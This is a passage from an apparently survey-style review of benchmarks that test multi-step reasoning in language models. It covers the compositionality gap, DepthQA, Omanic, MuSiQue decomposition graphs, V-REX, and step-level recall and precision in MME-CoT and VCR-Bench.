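A system may fail a sub-question because the wording is strange rather than because it skipped a step. Tang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Even under the looser rule, DFGN fails the second sub-question for 26% of the main questions it gets right, DecompRC for 16% and CogQA for 14%. These sub-questions give the bridge entity, so the systems can't be failing because they don't know it, and a system that matches words should still find the answer. The change of wording alone seems to have caused many of these failures, and probably some of those on the first sub-question too.

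Several facts suggest that wording is not the whole explanation. People corrected the sub-questions, and HotpotQA's standard training set includes about 18,000 mostly single-step questions, so simple questions were not new to systems trained on it. DecompRC's reading model was also trained on questions with words randomly dropped and question words replaced, to prepare it for clumsy wording, yet DecompRC still failed at least one sub-question about as often as CogQA. In a test on 50 questions, Min, Zhong and colleagues found that DecompRC did nearly as well with sub-questions cut out by its program (69.4 F1) as with ones that people wrote freely (70.8). But its reading model had been trained on such questions, so the result may not apply to DFGN.

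In *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, Malon and Bai (2020) trained one model to write follow-up questions and gave these to a second model trained only on single-step questions. Even when given the correct paragraph, the second model matched the reference answer for 14.7% of the follow-ups and 27.6% of the original questions. Bad follow-ups explain part of the gap. For example, when the original question asked when the civil war that defeated Alexander Kerensky ended, the first model asked for the name of the Russian civil war. Original questions that never needed a second step also explain part of the gap.

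A sub-question can also leave out information from the main question. Min, Zhong and colleagues asked people to answer 50 bridge questions using only the sub-questions. The participants scored 72.7 F1 and failed on 15 questions, and the researchers attributed seven of these failures to the decomposition. One main question asks which animal races each year as part of a certain college football game. Its first sub-question asks only which game, and several games in the paragraphs fit.

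Tang and colleagues' checkers may have caught such cases, but the paper reports no human score for the 1,000 items, so we don't know how many a careful person would get wrong. The problem can also arise when a sub-question is clear. The main question links the Schwarzenegger film to Guns N' Roses, which points to *End of Days* rather than *True Lies*. A system might use that clue to identify the film, then pick the wrong one when the sub-question omits it.

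### A test of behaviour

These systems don't write chains of thought either, so the test examines their behaviour, not an explanation. A wrong answer to a sub-question suggests that the system lacks the fact or can't find it from that wording. Even if the system answers correctly, it may not have used that fact to answer the main question.

Two of the systems produce something like an explanation. DecompRC, for example, generates and answers its own sub-questions to reach its final answer. But Tang and colleagues gave it their sub-questions as new questions, so their results don't show whether the steps it took for the main question were right.

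Xiao and colleagues present the path DFGN takes through the names as a reasoning chain. They say a ground-truth chain is "very hard to define and label", so they checked instead whether the path passed through the sentences that HotpotQA's workers had marked. Where it was possible to reach all of these sentences, the highest-scoring path did so in 7.4% of cases, and at least one of the ten highest-scoring paths reached each sentence in 41.0%. They call these chains reliable, but even much higher figures would show only that a path visits the right sentences. DFGN's language model reads the question and all the selected paragraphs together before the path begins, so it could already have matched "Guns N' Roses" with 1999.

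## Correct sub-answers, wrong final answer: Compositional Celebrities, DepthQA and Omanic

The systems that Tang and colleagues tested could often give the year of the Guns N' Roses promo without being able to name the film. A model can also answer every sub-question correctly and still get the main question wrong. VQA-introspect counted cases where only the sub-question was answered correctly, but each score covered a single sub-question. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this failure and introduced a way to measure it in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*.

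### The compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows all the parts:

gap = (all sub-answers right, main answer wrong) / (all sub-answers right)

Consistency starts from the main questions that the model answers correctly, so a model can have high consistency and a large gap.

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-step questions. It gets both sub-questions right for 50 of them, but gets the main question right for only 30 of those 50, so the gap is 20/50 = 40%. It also answers 10 other main questions correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong, perhaps through a shortcut.

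Several later papers use the same name, or a similar one, for different quantities. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide by the number of wrong main answers. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark whose questions combine a commonsense choice with a calculation, subtracts accuracy on the main question from the share of questions with both steps right. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joins pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other, and compares accuracy on the pairs with the product of the two separate accuracies. If the model in the example gets 70 of the first sub-questions right and 60 of the second, the four measures come out very differently:

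| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press and colleagues | 20 failures out of 50 questions with both parts right | 40% |
| Meng and colleagues | The same 20 failures out of 60 wrong main answers | 33% |
| *AgentCoMa* | 50% with both parts right, minus 40% with the main answer right | 10 points |
| *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* | 70% × 60% = 42%, minus 40% | 2 points |

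Only the calculation by Press and colleagues gives the chance that the model fails when it gets every part right. The two subtractions give smaller numbers because the 10 shortcut answers offset half of the failures. The product also assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other, which isn't true of this model.

### Compositional Celebrities and self-ask

Press and colleagues built Compositional Celebrities, a dataset that pairs facts a model has probably seen often but rarely together. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reuses 6,547 of the dataset's prompts. They cover 14 question types, each about an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, and the intermediate answers are 117 countries. One question is "What is the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?" To answer it, a model needs to know that Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's capital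 is Mexico City.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 2020 to 2022 and found a gap of roughly 40% that didn't shrink as the models grew. Larger models improved faster on the sub-questions than on the main questions, so they recalled more facts without getting better at combining them.

Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap, and a method that Press and colleagues call *self-ask* did better still. The prompt contains solved examples in which the writer asks whether follow-up questions are needed, writes one, answers it, and continues until the final answer. The model imitates this format in one context, whereas later methods answer each sub-question separately. The fixed format also makes it easy to pass each follow-up to a search engine, which improved accuracy further. These results are dated, but researchers still use the gap as a measure.

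### The gap in newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and a wider range of tasks. They gave each model ten solved pairs, such as a book title and its author's birth year, and then a new title. The model had to reply with the answer alone. The table shows the gap over four tasks with 100 examples each:

| Comparison | Gap |
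| --- | --- |
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o to the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

Larger models do have a smaller gap here, unlike in GPT-3, but the improvement levels off, and the gap is no smaller for the 405-billion-parameter Llama than for the 70-billion one. The percentages aren't comparable with the 40% for GPT-3, because these tasks include arithmetic and translation and the prompts are much terser. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, which probably accounts for some of their advantage. Khandelwal and Pavlick don't speculate much about o4-mini, since OpenAI hasn't published how it works.

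On *AgentCoMa*, models solved both steps separately for 80% of the questions on average but the combined question for 51%, and the difference was as large for reasoning models as for others. At most 51 of every 80 questions with both steps right can have had a right final answer, so the gap as Press and colleagues define it is at least 36%.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a controlled training study in which the intermediate answer is always one of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, the model could name someone's friend and give the friend's birthday, but it almost always failed when asked, "What is the birthday of X's friend?"

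Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined how Llama 3 (3B) gets these questions right, using a technique that translates the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model turns an English word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite appears in the middle layers before the Spanish word does. When it goes from a film to the director's birth year, the director's name doesn't appear, although the model gives the right year and can name the director when asked separately.

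The method may miss some intermediate results, but a second decoding method gave similar findings. Across tasks, how clearly the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to how often the model was right (r² = 0.22). A model can therefore answer correctly, apparently without using the intermediate fact, even when it has learned that fact.

### Unstable knowledge and failed combination

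The gap is measured as if one correct answer to a sub-question proves that the model knows the fact. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, object that the model may be right once and wrong when the wording changes. They wrote 390 questions about dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. A question counted towards the result only if the model correctly answered every paraphrase of each fact and every sub-question.

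This extra check threw out 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual test would have accepted, and the measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable knowledge therefore explains some of the gap. It doesn't explain the differences between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that all passed 88% to 90% of the checks on individual facts:

| Model | Training | Failures on questions with two facts |
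| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human ratings | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitating written reasoning | 9 of 19 |

The samples are tiny, and the models also differ in ways other than their training, but nine failures in 19 against none in 17 is unlikely to be chance. With six or more facts, every model failed on at least two-thirds of the questions. When Yu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, the failure rate fell to between a third and a fifth of what it had been. They conclude that much of the failure comes from having to combine the facts while producing the answer, and that the models can often combine them if they have room to write.

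Supplying the facts in the prompt didn't remove the failure, so looking them up wasn't the main obstacle. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented facts about family trees, positions and numbers, and it answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases. It got the main answer wrong in 28 of those 36 (78%), based on adding up their figures for each task type, although they report a total of 88.9%.

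Some apparent failures to combine sub-answers may be problems with how the model expresses its answer. Meng and colleagues translated Tang and colleagues' decomposed HotpotQA questions into four languages and tested Google's Gemma 3 (27B). The model had answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the main questions it got wrong. They then had it answer the sub-questions in order and put both answers in the final prompt, which raised its average F1 score on these cases from 7 to 40. The second sub-question has the same answer as the main question, so the model only needed to repeat that answer. A score of 40 therefore suggests that part of the problem is how the model words its answer, or which language it uses.

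### DepthQA: questions at three depths

Birthplaces and birthdays have one-word answers, and the parts fit together in one obvious way. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) built the DepthQA dataset to test questions that need an explanation. It starts from 91 questions that people wrote about college textbooks, mostly in mathematics and the sciences. One asks why training a neural network takes less time with ReLU than with sigmoid or tanh, three functions that a network can apply to its internal numbers.

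They sort questions into three depths, adapted from a scheme that educators use for school tests:

- **Depth 1** asks for a fact or concept, such as what an activation function is.
- **Depth 2** asks how to apply concepts or follow a procedure.
- **Depth 3** asks for analysis or justification, as the ReLU question does.

GPT-4 Turbo split each depth-3 question into up to four depth-2 questions, and each of those into up to four depth-1 questions. After removing near-duplicates, DepthQA has 359 questions at depth 2 and 1,121 at depth 1. Human reviewers checked about a quarter of the dataset. They judged that the simpler questions fully covered what the harder one needed in 83.5% of cases, and that 89.5% of the simpler questions didn't give away the harder question's answer.

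GPT-4 Turbo also marked every answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. Ko and colleagues then defined two discrepancies:

- forward discrepancy = max(0, (average mark on the simpler questions − mark on the harder question) / 4)
- backward discrepancy = max(0, (average mark on the harder questions − mark on the simpler question) / 4)

Dividing by 4, the largest possible difference, puts the result between 0 and 1. If a model averages 4.5 on the depth-2 questions and scores 3 on the depth-3 question that depends on them, the forward discrepancy is 1.5/4 = 0.375. Forward discrepancy is similar to the compositionality gap but uses graded scores instead of right or wrong. Backward discrepancy corresponds to poor consistency, since the model does well on the hard question but worse on its parts. The forward average includes only cases in which the model averaged more than 4 on the shallower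 questions, and the backward average includes only cases in which it averaged more than 4 on the deeper ones.

| Model | Average mark, depth 1 | Average mark, depth 3 | Forward discrepancy | Backward discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 3.83 | 3.17 | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 4.02 | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | 4.48 | 4.29 | 0.093 | 0.075 |
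| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.27 | 4.01 | 0.078 | 0.063 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | 4.76 | 4.65 | 0.053 | 0.044 |

The stronger models have smaller discrepancies in both directions. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that averages 4.65 or more at every depth has little room for large differences. LLaMA 3 70B's forward discrepancy of 0.053 is about a fifth of a mark.

The formulas also replace every negative difference with zero, so positive and negative differences can't cancel out. If a model were equally good at both depths and the judge's marks varied randomly by a point, some questions would show a forward discrepancy and others a backward one, and both averages would be above zero. Small values like those for LLaMA 3 70B are therefore weak evidence of real inconsistency. The difference between 0.176 and 0.053 is more informative, though the weaker model's marks may also vary more.

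Ko and colleagues read some of the backward cases and found that models could often explain a concept but not carry out the procedure behind it. Both LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B explained well why continued fractions matter for describing knots and tangles, then failed to describe how to construct a tangle for a given number. The supposedly simpler question was harder for them because it required exact steps. Ko and colleagues suspect that memorized text explains some of these cases, but their analysis is difficult to use because they contradict themselves on whether a high value of their memorization measure means familiar or unfamiliar text.

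In another DepthQA experiment, the simpler questions came first in the conversation. This helped small models, especially on depth-3 questions, but did little for larger ones, whose scores sometimes fell. The small models that improved were probably failing to recall the relevant knowledge on their own.

### Omanic: four steps with reviewed answers

DepthQA's long answers need a judge. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) returns to short answers that a program can mark, and uses longer chains. It has 967 questions, each with four sub-questions, their answers and a diagram of which sub-questions depend on which. One main question asks for the political party founded in a certain year in the country where the playwright of *Candida* was a citizen. To find the year, the reader has to count the committees of three that seven candidates could form and subtract that number from 1968.

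The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, and in outline the sub-questions are:

1. Who wrote Candida? (Bernard Shaw)
2. Which country was Shaw a citizen of? (Ireland)
3. How many ways are there to pick a committee of three from seven people? (35)
4. Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

To make these questions, Gu and colleagues took two-step questions from MuSiQue, looked up related facts in a database drawn from Wikipedia, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write further steps, at least one of them mathematical. Ten students then spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions. They verified each sub-answer, corrected errors where possible, and dropped the questions they couldn't fix.

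Gu and colleagues tested models in two ways, once with instructions to return only the letter of an option and once with instructions to think step by step first. For each sub-question they supplied the correct answers to the earlier ones. The table gives the share of correct choices:

| | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, CoT | Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
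| Sub-question 1 | 85.6% | 93.8% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| Sub-question 2 | 87.0% | 95.7% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| Sub-question 3 | 84.8% | 92.7% | 87.5% | 93.4% |
| Sub-question 4 | 66.1% | 79.6% | 68.5% | 80.1% |
| Main question | 49.2% | 70.8% | 55.4% | 73.1% |

Omanic presents Claude Sonnet 4.6's 73.11% as the best that current models achieve. That is the highest score in its main table, but its appendix has higher scores for older models, including 76.95% for Claude Opus 4.1. With 967 questions, the margin of error on each score is nearly three points either way, so the ranking of the top models means little. Nobody appears to have published Omanic scores for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

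Gu and colleagues grouped the main questions by how many sub-questions a model got wrong, and averaged the results over models. When a model got all four sub-questions right, it answered only about 60% of the main questions correctly without CoT, a compositionality gap of about 40%. CoT raised accuracy in this group by 21.9 points, cutting the gap to about 18%. The gain shrank with each additional wrong sub-answer, and with three wrong it was gone (−0.7 points).

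This pattern fits the explanation that writing out steps helps a model combine facts it has but can't supply facts it lacks. Yu and colleagues found much the same for dates, and self-ask rests on the same idea. The pattern is good evidence that the gap under direct answering arises partly because the model can't write out intermediate steps.

But the other way of measuring finds no gap. With CoT, multiplying Claude Sonnet 4.6's four sub-question scores gives 67%, and it answered 73% of the main questions correctly. Without CoT, the figures are 48% and 55%. The model must be getting some main questions right despite missing a step, or its sub-question errors must cluster on the same main questions. This surplus is compatible with the 40% in the group with no errors, as in the 100-question example, where shortcuts cancelled out half of the failures.

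### Why the last step looks hardest

Errors rise at the end of the chain. Without CoT, models got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time when Gu and colleagues gave them correct answers to the earlier steps, and 33.0% of the time when the models used their own earlier answers, so that mistakes could carry over. Most errors at the fourth step therefore didn't come from earlier mistakes, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that later steps are harder in themselves.

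The Irish example suggests another reason. Its fourth sub-question takes two steps, subtracting 35 from 1968 and then knowing which party dates from 1933, while the first requires only knowing who wrote a play. If many final sub-questions are like this, a model will do worse on them wherever they appear in the chain. A fair test of the effect of position would put equally difficult questions first and last.

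The fourth sub-question also has the same answer and the same four options as the main question. A model that gets all four sub-questions right has therefore already picked the correct letter, so when it fails the main question, the difference is that it had to find the premises itself. But it may have picked the letter by luck. If a model either knows the answer or chooses at random, a score of 66% on the fourth sub-question means that it knew about 55% of the answers and guessed another 11% correctly. A sixth of its right answers would then be lucky, and many of those would go wrong when it had to choose again, which inflates the 40%.

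The options can also help a model by giving away the middle of the chain. All four parties are Irish, so a model can work out 35 and then 1933 and choose Fine Gael without knowing who wrote Candida or where he was a citizen. Scores drop steeply without options. Claude Opus 4.5 with CoT chose the right option for 76.7% of the questions, but its free-form answer matched the reference for only 44.5%. Some of that drop comes from exact matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, as it did for HotpotQA.

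### Questions chosen because models failed them

Gu and colleagues also filtered the questions that Claude had written. They ran four small models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and discarded any question that two or more of them answered correctly. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it selects on the outcome that the gap measures, because questions whose parts combine easily are the most likely to be removed. Qwen3-8B, one of the four models, scores 25.7% on the final set when it answers directly, about what random guessing among four options would score. The 40% figure therefore applies to hard questions, and Gu and colleagues don't report the gap on the questions they removed.

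Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, did this openly with mathematics problems. They had GPT-5.4 write a list of intermediate goals for each problem, with answers that a program could check. They kept the problems that a small base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in all eight attempts, even though it solved each goal at least once in eight tries. They call the resulting 354 problems a stress set and warn that the shares they report describe this set, not mathematics in general.

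They then tested six models on each problem alone, with the list of goals, and with the list and all the answers. For 33% to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every goal separately but failed the problem even when given the goals and their answers. After the researchers removed cases in which another model suspected a marking error, the range was 24% to 37%. On one problem, a version of Qwen3-8B solved both goals in all eight attempts but failed the whole problem in all eight, even when given both answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

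Much of the help came from the list of goals itself. One of the models, which the researchers had trained on such goals, solved 96 problems when given only the problem, 123 when also given the list, and 140 when the list included correct answers. When the list included wrong answers, it solved 119, nearly as many as with no answers. The model apparently didn't depend much on the supplied answers, or it detected that they were wrong.

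Wang and colleagues leave the final step out of their sub-questions because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. They therefore never test that step separately, so if a model fails only because the last step is hard, the error counts as a failure to combine. Omanic includes the last step as a sub-question and finds that models do worst on it. If Gu and colleagues had left it out, many of the errors on that step would have looked like failed combination too. Whether a failure counts as missing knowledge or failed combination therefore depends partly on how the question writer divides the end of the problem.

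### The text the models wrote

Researchers can use these benchmarks to decide what to fix in a model. If a model misses the third sub-question, it lacks a fact or can't do a calculation. If it gets all four right and the main question wrong, teaching it more facts probably won't help, but giving it room to write out its reasoning or training it differently might.

Neither result shows whether a model followed the steps it wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 1,800 tokens per question on Omanic with CoT, but the multiple-choice score depends only on the final letter, and the sub-question scores come from separate prompts. The 21.9-point gain shows that models do better when they write first, but not that they used the particular steps they wrote. Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples with films and directors show that a model can reach the right answer without going through the expected middle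 step.

A model that writes "Shaw, Ireland, 35, 1933, Fine Gael" and answers all four sub-questions correctly may have worked through the chain in that order. Or it may have seen four Irish parties, worked out 1933 and added Shaw because the question mentions his play. Its scores on Omanic would be the same in both cases.

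## Comparing a model's own steps with a reference decomposition

Some researchers grade the steps a model writes by comparing them with a decomposition prepared beforehand and counting how many of the reference steps appear. Gu and colleagues didn't grade the text that models wrote before answering Omanic's main questions.

Comparing a model's steps with a reference decomposition requires questions that come with one. *MuSiQue* (2022), by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, has questions of two to four steps, made by joining single-step questions. Each question comes with its sub-questions and their answers, the paragraph that supports each answer, and a record of which sub-questions depend on which.

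### Writing the decomposition with less and less help

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked nine models to decompose 2,417 MuSiQue questions into graphs. Each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the numbers of the supporting paragraphs, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first one's answer. In Omanic's question about the author of *Candida*, the author is needed only to find his country, so an arrow from the author directly to the main question would be an error.

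There are three settings:

- **Setting A:** The model receives the sub-questions, their answers and the paragraphs, and only has to draw the arrows.
- **Setting B:** The model receives the sub-questions and the paragraphs, and has to supply the answers, the paragraph numbers and the arrows.
- **Setting C:** The model receives only the main question and the paragraphs, and has to write the whole graph.

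In setting C, the researchers use an embedding model to match the evaluated model's sub-questions to the reference ones. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two sub-questions match if their lists have a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. The match ignores the answers, so a model that asks who wrote *Candida* and wrongly answers "Oscar Wilde" has still recovered that step.

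| Model | Arrows in setting A (F1) | Answers in setting B (F1) | Reference steps recovered in setting C | Reference arrows recovered in setting C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.697 | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.468 | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.419 | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.899 | 0.625 | 80.0% | 61.2% |

The gap between models widens as questions require more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 97.3% of the steps on two-step questions and 91.7% on four-step questions, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 91.8% to 59.0%. Llama wrote about one step fewer than the reference on the four-step questions, so it may have merged some of the missing steps into others. Even Claude's graph matched the reference on all steps, arrows and evidence for only 48% of the questions.

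Liu and colleagues conclude that connecting steps and answering them are separate abilities, because GPT-5 draws better arrows between steps than Llama-3.1-70B but gives worse answers. They may be right, but the answer score is based on shared words, so, as with HotpotQA, a model loses marks for wording a correct answer differently. This may account for some of GPT-5's low score.

The prompt's format also affects the graph. The prompt included a small sample graph with no arrow to the main question. Although it told the models not to copy the sample's pattern, 47% of the graphs that Qwen3-8B drew in setting A were disconnected. When the researchers gave the sample neutral placeholder names and an arrow to the main question, that share fell to 1%, and exact agreement with the reference arrows rose from 44% to 79%. The questions and the model were the same, so many of the original errors came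 from imitating the sample.

The researchers describe the graph as an output, "not the model's hidden reasoning process", and their design fits this description. In setting C, the prompt asks for the level of detail usual in such datasets, typically two to five sub-questions. Claude's 96% therefore shows that it can write a decomposition much like MuSiQue's when asked, which is useful for building software on such graphs.

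A second experiment suggests that models don't need the reference steps. Llama-3.1-70B answered each question ten times, and its most common answer counted. That answer matched the reference answer on 46% of the questions when the model answered directly, 57% when it wrote its own chain, and 56% when it received the reference sub-questions and arrows and gave a short answer to each sub-question. The model's own steps helped about as much as MuSiQue's, although the comparison is imperfect because the prompt with the reference steps didn't let the model write any further reasoning.

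### Choosing sub-questions and answering them

A model can score low on recovered steps because it didn't know what to ask or because it couldn't answer. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes for questions about images. Five annotators with PhD-level training wrote chains of two to six questions that lead to a final question, and checked one another's chains in two rounds.

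In the *planning* task, the model receives the final question and picks the most helpful next sub-question from a list. If the final question is who was responsible for a car accident, a helpful sub-question is about the condition of the two vehicles, and an unhelpful one is about how many vehicles there are. The model then receives the correct answer to the sub-question it picked, so its ability to answer doesn't affect the score. In the *following* task, the model receives the annotators' sub-questions in order and picks an answer to each. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation, so mistakes can carry over.

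Each score is the share of correct picks before the final question. With multiple choice, a program can do the marking, and nobody has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the planning score depends heavily on the wrong options, most of which GPT-5 wrote. Fan and colleagues also tried the task with eight options instead of four:

| Model | Following | Planning, four options | Planning, eight options |
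| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 84% | 86% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 84% | 56% |
| InternVL3-38B | 74% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 73% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 60% | 33% | 14% |

Small models are much better at following steps than at planning them, while the strongest models do both about equally well. Most models answered the final question correctly more often when they went through the steps. GPT-5 got 77% of the final questions right when answering directly, 86% in the planning task and 81% in the following task.

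The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. When GPT-5 picked at least one unhelpful sub-question, it still got the final answer right 84% of the time, compared with 86% overall. When it gave at least one wrong answer in the following task, that fell to 54%. The larger models, which can see the image throughout, apparently don't depend much on the sub-question they pick. For them, the planning score mostly measures whether they can recognize the annotators' route.

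### Recall and precision over steps

In V-REX, the model never writes a chain of its own. Two other benchmarks from 2025 let it answer freely and then mark its text with two measures, which the HotpotQA section applied to words and which here apply to steps:

- recall = reference steps that appear in the chain / all reference steps
- precision = correct steps in the chain / all steps in the chain that receive a mark

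*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures recall and precision on 837 reasoning questions about images, and *VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does so on 1,034 questions about videos. In both, a language model drafted the reference steps and people corrected them. GPT-4o splits each response into steps, then checks which reference steps appear in it (recall) and which of the response's own steps are correct (precision). Both benchmarks combine the two into an F1 score.

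A case from VCR-Bench shows how this works. The question is how many news anchors appear in a video, and the answer is two. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also answered two, but it had counted the wrong people:

| Reference step | What the model wrote |
| --- | --- |
| A man opens the programme as the first anchor | The man at the desk is an anchor |
| The people who follow are reporters or interviewees | A man in a warehouse could be another anchor |
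| At about 2:10, a woman in the studio appears as the second anchor | Nobody else looks like an anchor, so there are two |

Only the first reference step appears in the response, so recall is 1/3. Only the first of the model's three steps is correct, so precision and F1 are also 1/3. Scoring the final answer alone would give the model full marks.

The benchmarks treat steps that are missing from the reference differently. Suppose the model had added that the first man wears a tie, which is true but not in the reference. In VCR-Bench, GPT-4o would set this step aside as irrelevant, and precision would stay at 1/3. In MME-CoT, a step missing from the reference still counts as correct if it is logically valid or describes the image accurately, so precision would rise to 2/4. A model can therefore raise its MME-CoT precision by adding accurate but irrelevant descriptions, although Jiang and colleagues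 measure relevance separately.

The main results for some of the models are:

| Benchmark | Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MME-CoT | Kimi k1.5 (150-question sample) | 49.3% | 92.0% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| MME-CoT | GPT-4o | 51.2% | 85.4% | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| MME-CoT | QVQ-72B | 50.5% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| MME-CoT | Virgo-72B | 49.2% | 79.5% | 60.8% | 41.8% |
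| VCR-Bench | o1 | 56.9% | 70.1% | 62.8% | 56.7% |
| VCR-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.4% | 44.6% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| VCR-Bench | InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.6% | 66.0% | 21.2% | 33.0% |

Jiang and colleagues report that QVQ and Virgo, which write long chains, answer more questions correctly than GPT-4o but have lower recall. They infer that such models sometimes reach right answers while skipping steps. The averages are weak evidence for this, because Virgo's lead over GPT-4o is only about ten questions out of 837 and the recall figures include questions the models got wrong.

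Most models in VCR-Bench have higher precision than recall, so Qi and colleagues conclude that leaving steps out is a more common problem than getting them wrong. But a step missing from the text may still have happened inside the model, or the model may not have needed it. InternVideo2.5-8B writes very little and has a much lower F1 than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet it answers slightly more questions correctly. Qi and colleagues attribute such low scores to some models not following the instruction to answer step by step, so F1 partly measures how much a model writes.

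They also report a correlation of 0.89 between models' F1 scores and their accuracy, and take it as confirmation that the evaluation works. Much of that correlation comes from the five commercial models, which do well on both measures, and two very weak models, which do badly on both. Among the other 12 models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.36. Some drop is normal when the models are more alike, but F1 isn't very good at ranking models of similar strength. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a model is more likely to answer a particular question correctly when its chain for that question is good.

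Precision measures whether steps are sound, though both teams sometimes call accurate steps "faithful" or "reliable". It also penalizes a chain for an early mistake that the chain later corrects. Jiang and colleagues partly make up for this by separately scoring reflections, the passages in which a model goes back over its work. A reflection counts as valid if it correctly identifies a mistake or confirms a conclusion with a new insight. GPT-4o marked about 60% of the reflections by QVQ and Virgo as valid, and 72% of those by Kimi k1.5.

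### Answering the sub-questions from the chain

Reference steps can also serve as a comprehension test. *StepER* (2025) checks whether the sub-questions can be answered from the written reasoning alone. If a chain includes the facts that Brazil hosted the 2016 Olympics and that its capital is Brasília, a reader with only this text can answer both sub-questions from our earlier example. But if it contains only "The answer is Brasília", the reader can't tell which country hosted the Games.

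Having a reader answer the sub-questions from the chain tolerates differences in wording and detail better than matching sentences does. A chain that goes from Rio de Janeiro to Brazil to Brasília has an extra step, but it still contains both answers. However, it is hard to make the reader rely only on the text. Almost any language model can name the capital of Brazil, so a model acting as the reader may answer correctly from memory, and the chain then gets credit for a step it doesn't contain. Using invented facts, or running the reader again without the chain, would help detect this.

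The check tests whether the text contains the information, so it would pass a chain that states the right intermediate answers but then doesn't use them.

### Valid routes that nobody listed

All these scores treat the reference as the standard, although a question may have several good solutions. MME-CoT does the most to allow for this. Its annotators had to supply every method they could find, and it scores a response's recall against the method the response matches best.

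Suppose that the reference for 15 × 12 lists both of the solutions from earlier, one with the results 150, 30 and 180 and the other with 60 and 180. As in MME-CoT, the final answer counts as a step. If the matcher compares the results of the steps, four responses would score as follows:

| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 × 4 = 60, 60 × 3 = 180 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 100% |
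| 15 × 2 = 30, 12 ÷ 2 = 6, 30 × 6 = 180 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 80% |
| 15 × 10 = 150, 15 × 2 = 30, 150 + 30 = 170 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 67% |
| 180 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 67% |

The rule helps the first response, whose recall would be only 1/3 if the reference contained just the first solution. The second response is equally sound but loses marks because the reference doesn't include its method. The last response shows no working, but it matches half of the shorter solution, so it scores as well as a chain with two correct steps and a wrong answer.

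In V-REX, a model whose own route isn't listed can lose marks and also get the final answer wrong. One question asks how many cars are fully visible in a picture. Left to itself, the model checked the cars one by one and correctly counted three. It got the count wrong in the planning task and when it had to follow the annotators' sub-questions. Fan and colleagues conclude that the annotators' sub-questions were incompatible with the model's way of searching the image. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can fail on the reference route and still be able to solve the problem.

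Liu and colleagues count a reference arrow as recovered if the model's graph connects the two steps, directly or through other steps. This allows the model to break the same route into smaller steps, but they acknowledge that it still can't cover every valid alternative.

### Errors in the automatic matcher

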